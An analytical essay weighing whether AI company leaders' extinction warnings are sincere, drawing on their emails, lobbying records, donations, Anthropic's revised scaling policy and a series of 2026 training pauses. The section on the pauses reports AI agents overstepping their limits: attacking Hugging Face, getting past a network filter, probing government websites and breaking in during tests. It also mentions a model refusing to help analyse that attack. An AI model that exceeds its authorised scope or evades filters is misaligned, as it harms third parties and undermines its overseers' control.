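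The emails show that the founders discussed safety from the beginning. In June 2015 Altman told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement" of their new laboratory. That November he proposed requiring board approval before the laboratory released any technology that might endanger humanity.

But Altman wanted Musk to support the project when he wrote these emails. Musk had compared AI to summoning a demon eight months before, so writing about safety was also a good way to persuade him. This doesn't make Altman insincere, since he had published his own warning in February, but the emails add less evidence that he believed it than one might expect from private messages.

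A 2017 email that risked annoying its reader is better evidence. In it, Ilya Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his plan for OpenAI could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). Sutskever also wrote that he and his colleagues shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship" (The Tech Emails Files). The two men had something to gain because they wanted more control for themselves. But they were arguing as if AGI would be immensely powerful, in a negotiation they did not expect the public to read about.

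The fear in this email, as in much of the correspondence, is mainly about who would control AI. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". A person could believe all this without thinking that AI would kill everyone. The messages are stronger evidence for the founders' claim that they took powerful AI seriously than for any particular estimate of extinction risk.

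Fortune (2026) reports that Musk told the jury at the trial that AI "could kill us all" and traced OpenAI's founding to an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours his own species. Musk was a plaintiff who wanted the jury to believe that OpenAI had begun as a mission to protect humanity, so his testimony is weaker evidence than what he said in 2014. Lovely cites several independent sources for Page's view that superintelligence would be the next step in evolution. If those sources are right, some powerful people privately expect superintelligence to replace humanity and have no interest in warning anyone.

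In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI was then publicly promoting openness as a principle. The exchange shows that the founders were willing to withhold a commercial reason for a principle they promoted in public. It does not show that they exaggerated the danger of AI.

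Altman had a similar plan for regulation. In May 2015 he told Musk that their laboratory would obviously "aggressively support all regulation". A month later he suggested waiting until the laboratory had got going to publish a letter asking for regulation. He may have wanted to give the letter more authority, because people who build AI know more about it. The delay would also have let OpenAI help design the rules from inside the industry.

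Brockman's private notes are the closest to direct evidence of a motive, because he wrote them for himself. In September 2017 he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The judge quoted this in her order sending Musk's lawsuit to trial, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replied that Musk had quoted fragments misleadingly, and that he had himself agreed that year to a for-profit structure. OpenAI has a point about the missing context, but the question is hard to read as anything other than interest in becoming a billionaire. Brockman could have had that interest and also feared extinction, so the note doesn't show whether he feared AI.

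The notes and emails reveal much more about Altman, Musk and Brockman than about Hassabis or today's Amodei, because no lawsuit has released a comparable collection of messages from inside Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Lovely quotes an anonymous employee of a leading company who had discussed the subject privately with "basically everyone relevant" and usually found genuine concern. This is some evidence of sincerity, but readers can't check who the employee was or what the founders had told him.

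### What they did when lawmakers proposed actual rules

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

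In 2025, companies had to decide whether to sign a voluntary code of practice for complying with the EU AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the risk of losing control of a model.

| Company | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | EU code, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Endorsed it | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Did not endorse it | Signed |
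| Google | Opposed it | Did not endorse it | Signed, with objections |
| Meta | Opposed it | Did not endorse it | Refused |
| xAI | Musk supported it | Took no prominent position | Signed only the safety chapter |

SB 1047 is strong evidence against the claim that large companies generally want rules to keep out small ones. The bill would have imposed costs on every company at the frontier, and as Lovely points out, Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it even though they could most easily have paid. Some start-ups and investors also opposed it because they feared that companies like Meta would stop giving away models that others could build on.

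The same lobbying casts doubt on OpenAI's claim to be afraid. In 2024 OpenAI argued that California should leave AI safety regulation to the federal government, but Altman later turned against the federal licensing he had asked for in 2023. OpenAI may sincerely have preferred one national law to many state ones, but in a March 2025 submission to the White House it asked for relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation, which would have left it with fewer obligations until a national law passed.

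OpenAI lobbied similarly in Europe. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a "high-risk system", and had argued against putting general-purpose models in that category, which carried the heaviest duties. The argument itself was reasonable, since GPT-3 was far less capable than today's models. Still, if OpenAI had been trying to use strict European rules against smaller rivals, it would not have worked so hard to make them less strict.

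OpenAI's record therefore fits Stoller's complaint better than Andreessen's. It has repeatedly supported regulation in general but resisted binding rules when lawmakers wrote them. Its signature on the European code is a limited exception, because companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the underlying law.

Anthropic, by contrast, has supported some regulation that would apply to it. In July 2024 it asked California to remove parts of SB 1047, an AI safety bill, including the state's power to penalise a company before any harm had occurred. After lawmakers changed the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Anthropic endorsed another California bill, SB 53, before it passed. In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would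 have spared his company many state rules.

Sacks called this behaviour regulatory capture. Amodei published a rebuttal a week after the accusation, and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei pointed out that SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with revenue of at least $500 million, and claimed that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. If he is right, the law is a poor way to hold back start-ups. It could still help Anthropic against Meta or xAI, which had published less about their safety practices and so had more to change.

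Anthropic's position on China is harder to interpret. Doctorow cites a report that Chinese models that anyone can download are only about four months behind the best American ones. The limits Amodei wants on chip sales and copying could reduce misuse, but would also protect Anthropic from its cheapest competitors. Anthropic's support for the policy alone doesn't show which reason mattered more.

Google's record shows the problem with attributing one motive to a company. Hassabis signed the 2023 Statement, but Google opposed SB 1047, the first serious American attempt to act on it. He may have been sincere but not the person who decided how Google lobbied. Meta has been more consistent. It has said little about extinction and strongly resisted rules about it. Musk's support for SB 1047 is some evidence that he is sincere, because the bill would have covered his own company, xAI. But xAI was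 trying to catch up with OpenAI at the time and might have welcomed anything that slowed the leaders.

In the summer of 2026 Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a proposal for regulation, and all three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. Axios compares their models for the regulator:

- Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block a model's release from its first day.
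- Hassabis prefers a body like the one that polices American stockbrokers. The industry would pay for it and the government would oversee it, and reviews would be voluntary at first.
- Altman suggests an American-led international forum, modelled on the nuclear watchdog in Vienna, that would certify countries and companies.

Hassabis's proposal looks the easiest for companies to influence, since they would fund the regulator and could initially ignore it. Amodei's would constrain them more, but they could still influence it. America's aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. All three proposals target the few most capable models, which spares most start-ups. But a newcomer that built one of these models would have to pass a process that its larger rivals had helped to design.

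Other large companies were still resisting regulation. Hindustan Times reports that in July 2026, a few days after OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face attack, American lawmakers moved to require a "kill switch" for AI systems. The next day 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter warning against regulation that would "drive innovation overseas".

### Money for elections

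Lobbyists can choose their words for each audience, so political donations are a useful check on what they say. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI. It raised about $125 million by the end of the year. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million of their own money. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, a New York politician who had sponsored a state law on AI safety.

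Meta set up its own funds to support candidates friendly to AI, and the New York Times reported in February 2026 that it planned to spend $65 million. The same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and is unrelated to the polling firm Public First.

These donations are strong evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole wants strict rules, because most of the money went to opponents of such rules. It is also hard to call Brockman, OpenAI's president, one of Andreessen's bootleggers when the two men funded the same campaign against regulation. OpenAI could reply that Brockman was spending his own money, but he probably would not give $25 million to fight such laws if he thought they were urgently needed to prevent extinction.

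Anthropic's $20 million donation is compatible with both fear and self-interest. If Amodei is right, candidates who favour safeguards would make AI safer, but they might also pass laws that suit a company which already follows many of the rules. The donation was tiny compared with the tens of billions Anthropic was raising, so it is better evidence of which side the company was on than of how much it was willing to sacrifice.

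### How investors reacted

Business Today reports that the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 worried investors, many of whom sold shares and pushed prices down. If the warnings worked as advertising, they should have made investors more eager to invest. The article does not give the size of the fall. Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet sold shares to the public, so the falls must have been in other companies, such as their suppliers.

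Investors would have had a reason to sell those shares whether or not they believed in the danger, because Anthropic and OpenAI might buy fewer chips if they trained new models more slowly. A fall in their price therefore suggests that investors took the slowdown seriously, but doesn't show that the extinction claim was bad for business.

A better test would look separately at how AI shares moved after the extinction warning and after the proposed slowdown. Coxon's post about extinction appeared on Tuesday 8 September, and Amodei proposed the slowdown the following Saturday, when markets were closed. If the warnings were marketing, AI shares should have done better than the rest of the market from Wednesday to Friday, even if they fell on Monday. But OpenAI had released a new model, Astra, the week before, which might explain part of any rise.

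Private investors reacted differently to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had to cut the valuation it was seeking that autumn, while Anthropic, whose prospectus mentioned existential risk, priced its shares above its proposed range. Both companies had called for a slower pace, so the warnings alone can't explain the difference. Anthropic's rapidly growing revenue and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents are more obvious reasons.

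Frightening people can also turn them against the companies. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* argues that the founders told the public AI might replace them or worse, then seemed baffled when people believed it. Alexander thinks a plot to profit from such warnings would be very stupid. He is probably right about a deliberate plot, but a warning could still help a company with some investors while hurting it with voters.

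Townhall mentions that when Hugging Face asked Claude to help analyse the July attack, Claude refused because of its safety restrictions, and Hugging Face used a Chinese model instead. Townhall takes this as proof that such restrictions weaken defenders, which may be true. The refusal is also weak evidence that Anthropic means what it says about misuse, because restrictions that existed only for show would probably not have driven away a customer in an emergency.

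### What remains after checking

The claim that executives invented the danger to sell AI fits the evidence worst. Musk, Altman and Amodei expressed their fears before they had AI companies, and many researchers who don't have AI companies share those fears. Most of the industry's largest firms dismissed the danger, opposed SB 1047 or both, so the industry as a whole did not promote the warnings.

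The theory that companies want rules to keep out start-ups fits OpenAI, Google and Meta poorly, because they fought the bill most likely to impose costs. It fits Anthropic a little better, since Anthropic supports regulation and might gain from it, but it doesn't easily explain the exemptions in SB 53. OpenAI's behavior is more consistent with a wish to choose its own regulator, because when it has asked for national or international rules, it has usually also objected to whatever law was closest to passing.

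The evidence can't show whether Anthropic's warnings express only sincere fear or sincere fear that the company has also learned to use to its advantage. Amodei's early statements are consistent with both, and his company has so far supported rules that it had the means to follow. It would be more informative to see whether Anthropic supported a rule that made the world safer but clearly helped its rivals at its expense, such as a requirement that the company with the most capable model pause first.

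## Have the warnings changed what companies and governments do?

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a rule that could have required it to stop training new models before its rivals did. It dropped the rule that month but still delayed its next model in November. OpenAI also stopped parts of its work several times that year, usually because its agents had just done something it did not want. The American government has mostly left the companies to supervise themselves.

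### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a set of if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to give serious help with a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready against misuse and theft. Anthropic wrote in the original policy that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

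A footnote weakened the promise. In 2023 it let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version of the policy widened the exception to cover any competitor that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. After that, Anthropic's promise to pause alone applied only while its rivals were either behind it or equally careful.

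Version 3.0, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, no longer implies a pause. If Anthropic trained a model and could not make it safe enough, the old policy would have required it to hold the model back or invoke the footnote. Now it can publish a report that calls the risk unacceptably high and still release the model. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve that report if the decision to release rests partly on how little the model adds to the danger from other developers' models.

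Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but moved the most demanding future ones to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. One recommendation is security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model. Anthropic will adopt these measures if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model now crosses it by making two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, happen in one. The old policy also had a lower threshold, for a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher. Reaching that one would have required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that the risks were acceptable. At the new threshold, Anthropic has to pursue the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects that the company describes as non-binding. Within nine months of the change,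 Anthropic warned investors that it might be about to cross the new threshold.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

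Politicians had also become more interested in competitiveness and economic growth than in safety. Some of the later safeguards were probably more than any single company could achieve. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls protection against the world's most capable hackers "currently not possible". The company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

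Williams and Freund describe another flaw in the old policy. Crossing a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that it had crossed one.

Many critics were angrier about how Anthropic had presented the old policy than about the new one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise its rules. But he concedes that people easily got the impression that the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible. A commenter on the LessWrong post said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company, and that he should hold it accountable.

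So the critics have a stronger case about trust than about the policy's text. Anthropic had the right to change the document, but its own staff had apparently told people to rely on it. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless. That goes too far, because the policy worked when compliance wasn't too burdensome. To comply with it, Anthropic developed better filters against weapons questions and put them into use in May 2025.

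Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. They had never thought it likely that Anthropic would actually pause, and they thought an honest weak promise was better than a strong one the company would break. They also objected that if a company can't act safely because its rivals won't, as Anthropic argued, it should campaign hard for laws that bind them all, and that Anthropic was not doing enough of this.

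### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed parts of their work at least six times between August and November 2026.

| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What continued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack | The training that prepares its latest models for customers | Two weeks | The launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
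| OpenAI, August | The same | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic, August | Break-ins by its own models during tests, it seems | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training exercises | Several weeks | The release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
| OpenAI, September | An agent that got past a network filter on 20 September | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it trusts its new safeguards | Work with less capable models |
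| OpenAI, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to stay within its authorised scope in tests | The model's public release, planned for October | No date given | GPT-6 Astra, already released |
| Anthropic, November | None, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Smaller research projects |

The August dates come from Axios and the companies' posts. The Wall Street Journal first reported the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, and IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* describes Anthropic's delay in November.

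News agencies gave different reasons for OpenAI's pause in September. Press Trust of India said the trigger was the filter incident, in which an agent in a training run had reached an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. The scope of the pause was also unclear. OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, where inference means running a finished model. The words "with tool-use" might apply to all three activities or only to inference. Newspapers assumed that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models altogether.

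The first five pauses came after something had already gone wrong. A manager who saw no chance of extinction could have ordered all of them, because agents that break into other companies bring lawsuits, angry customers and investigations. Carmakers recall cars with bad brakes for similar reasons. These pauses show that the companies can stop when they have to, but they are poor evidence that the companies stopped out of fear of extinction.

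Anthropic's November delay of its next AI model is the best candidate for a company decision changed by the warnings. Amodei wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. The weights are the billions of numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was not reacting to a safety or security incident, or to any serious suspicion of one. The company also put off releasing some of its advanced models widely, and limited how its own staff could use another. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

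Anthropic has both safety and commercial reasons to improve its security. A thief who stole Claude could use it to build weapons or sell it cheaply to Anthropic's customers.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It gave no figure, but the claim is believable because OpenAI held back its new model while its main rival was ahead. Mowshowitz, writing about Anthropic's prospectus in thezvi, judged that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available and would remain so at least until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. However, releasing the shelved model would also have hurt OpenAI, since few businesses want an agent that ignores its limits.

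Amodei argues that six weeks is a substantial delay, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead over OpenAI were three months, the delay would use up about half of it. He puts America's lead over China at six to twelve months, so the same delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

The delay looks smaller when compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. Evaluators at METR had found in early November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. At that pace, if Anthropic lost six weeks of a year, it would still do as much in the remaining 46 weeks as it would previously have done in 92. The actual loss is smaller because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

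Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, in addition to dozens it had already moved. That is roughly 2% of the about 5,300 staff it had at the end of September. The percentage slightly understates what the company is giving up, because some of these employees are senior technical leaders who would otherwise have been making the models more capable. Amodei said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

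Shareholders did not seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement, at $98.85. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that investors would punish a company for a delay of this length. Anthropic also announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, when it already had the money from the sale.

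### Evaluators inside the companies

The first step in Amodei's September plan was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. They would report incidents, check whether a company follows its own safety rules, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any agreement to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the officials who work inside some banks to supervise them.

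Anthropic had promised to do this whatever its rivals did, and Amodei wrote at the end of November that it had begun working with embedded evaluators. Musk and Hassabis said in September that they supported outside access, according to Cyprus Mail, though that is weaker than a commitment.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choices but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI described the agreements as meeting its commitments under September's White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes this is only a first phase. If it isn't, the accord will have let OpenAI replace Altman's pledge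 with a commitment that is easier to meet.

Under an earlier arrangement, METR's evaluators saw Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers whether a finding depended on missing evidence.

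Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the work was separate from the new embedded evaluators. He accepted that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check, but said that explaining what had sped up the company's research would show its rivals how to go faster too (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). His concern is reasonable, because that could make the race worse. But he also admitted that the details are commercially valuable, so outsiders can't tell how much of the secrecy is for their benefit.

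While METR was carrying out its assessment, Amodei asked the industry to slow down, but the evaluators thought that Anthropic's progress could get even faster by default.

The comparison with banks makes the present arrangement look stronger than it is. A bank's supervisors work for the state, which can order the bank to change what it does, whereas METR works with Anthropic's permission and can only report what it finds. The proposal in Amodei's second essay would partly fix this by giving government agencies or licensed testers mandatory access and letting regulators block a model's training, internal use or sale.

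### An agreement among the companies

Amodei's second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. He warned that some useful coordination would be legally difficult without government help.

The companies have so far exchanged proposals. On 30 November Altman and Brockman published an essay that asks AI laboratories to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and to require safeguards before each increase (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They argue that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it was too clever for anyone to understand. Under their proposal, the limits could rise as safety methods improved.

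To measure intelligence, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. If a model gives the actual next words probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n).

Suppose a text has two words left, and the model gives the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Their product is 1/16, so the perplexity is the square root of 16, which is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means a better model, so an upper limit on intelligence would be a lower limit on perplexity.

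The measure is a single number that a company can calculate cheaply during training. But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and don't capture the improvement that a model gets from reasoning step by step before it answers. OpenAI has begun to publish its own figures, which it considers commercially sensitive, but it calculates them on its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

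Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. OpenAI has no superintelligence, so it has not yet had to give anything up to keep this promise. Publishing the perplexity figures does put it at a small disadvantage, because rivals can use them to see how fast OpenAI is improving.

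OpenAI had given governments a larger role in June 2026, when its paper *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* said that democratic governments should decide the rules and that no one laboratory should decide the pace. The November essay relies on standards that the companies agree among themselves, which is the kind of self-regulation Karpf objects to. An agreement would also start with gaps, since Zuckerberg wants each company to set its own pace.

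OpenAI complained that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Evaluators inside every company might help solve this problem more than a shared measure of intelligence would.

### What Anthropic will do alone

Mowshowitz took Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would slow down only with the rest of the industry. The six-week delay goes a little further than that, because no other company had agreed to match it.

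Anthropic is also experimenting with a waiting period. When a newly trained model is more capable than its predecessors, the company will wait 14 days before using it to help develop the next one, to give researchers time to examine it. Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days in such cases.

A 60- to 90-day wait would be far more restrictive than a 14-day one. If a company trains four such models a year, a 14-day wait would leave its researchers unable to use the newest model for 56 days of the year. A 60- to 90-day wait would raise that to 240 to 360 days, so they would nearly always be working with an older model. They could presumably still use that older model, so even the longer wait would slow recursive self-improvement without stopping it.

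Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so these steps are as far as Anthropic has gone alone. As under the old Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic decides when they end. The old policy at least publicly specified in advance what should trigger a pause. But Anthropic never paused because of that policy, as far as the public knows, whereas the company has now delayed a model.

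### The United States and China

The third step was cooperation between governments, including China's. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. In its statement the following day, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

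Amodei welcomed the channel for reporting accidents. It could, for example, keep China from mistaking an attack on one of its power companies by an escaped American AI agent for an act of war. But reporting accidents does not slow AI development. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit their nuclear missiles until 1972.

Amodei also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, and Chinese state media have accused him of defending American dominance. But according to Cyprus Mail, China has also proposed to regulate AI safety, through duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. These measures are close to what Amodei wants from Congress, so the two countries disagree more about who should lead in AI than about how to make it safe.

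### The White House and Congress

In September, Trump rejected an AI slowdown, which he said would only benefit China. He called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and complained of "a sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres. But on 29 September he signed an accord on superintelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

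The two positions are compatible because the accord does not require anyone to slow down. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, though Trump described it as "morally binding". Signing required little of companies that already had safety teams and outside testers. Nvidia and Meta signed even though Huang had dismissed calls for a pause and Zuckerberg saw no need for coordination. The accord could still be useful if it gives auditors a reason to complain publicly when they find something wrong.

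The strongest proposal in Congress comes from the left. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar wrote after Amodei's second essay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) also cites AI safety experts who think Amodei's proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances. They would let a company keep improving its models as long as each one met the required safety thresholds.

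Whether Amodei's law would be enough depends on the tests. If regulators could reliably recognise dangerous models, the law would block them and allow safe ones, which is better than a ban for anyone who wants the medical benefits. But Anthropic gave up its own pause partly because its tests couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. A law with similar thresholds would have the same problem, and the regulator would have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Sanders and Casar's proposal would face it too, since somebody would have to judge whether a new model counted as superintelligent.

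Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a more basic doubt about whether good engineering and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. He thinks Amodei has to assume they can, because otherwise Anthropic's strategy of leading the race to improve everyone's behaviour would make no sense. He supports much of the proposed law, and agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter rules and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued.

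California, New York and the European Union already require the largest developers by law to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic says that voluntary policies like its own helped inform these requirements. Eleven other companies had adopted such policies by March 2026, according to Williams and Freund. These requirements are probably the clearest lasting effect of the earlier warnings, but they are limited, because a company that has to publish its safety policy can still publish a weaker one, as Anthropic did in February.

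Congress had made little progress on any AI bill by mid-September. Any bill it has not passed will lapse in January 2027, when the members elected in the 3 November midterms take their seats. Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce theirs.
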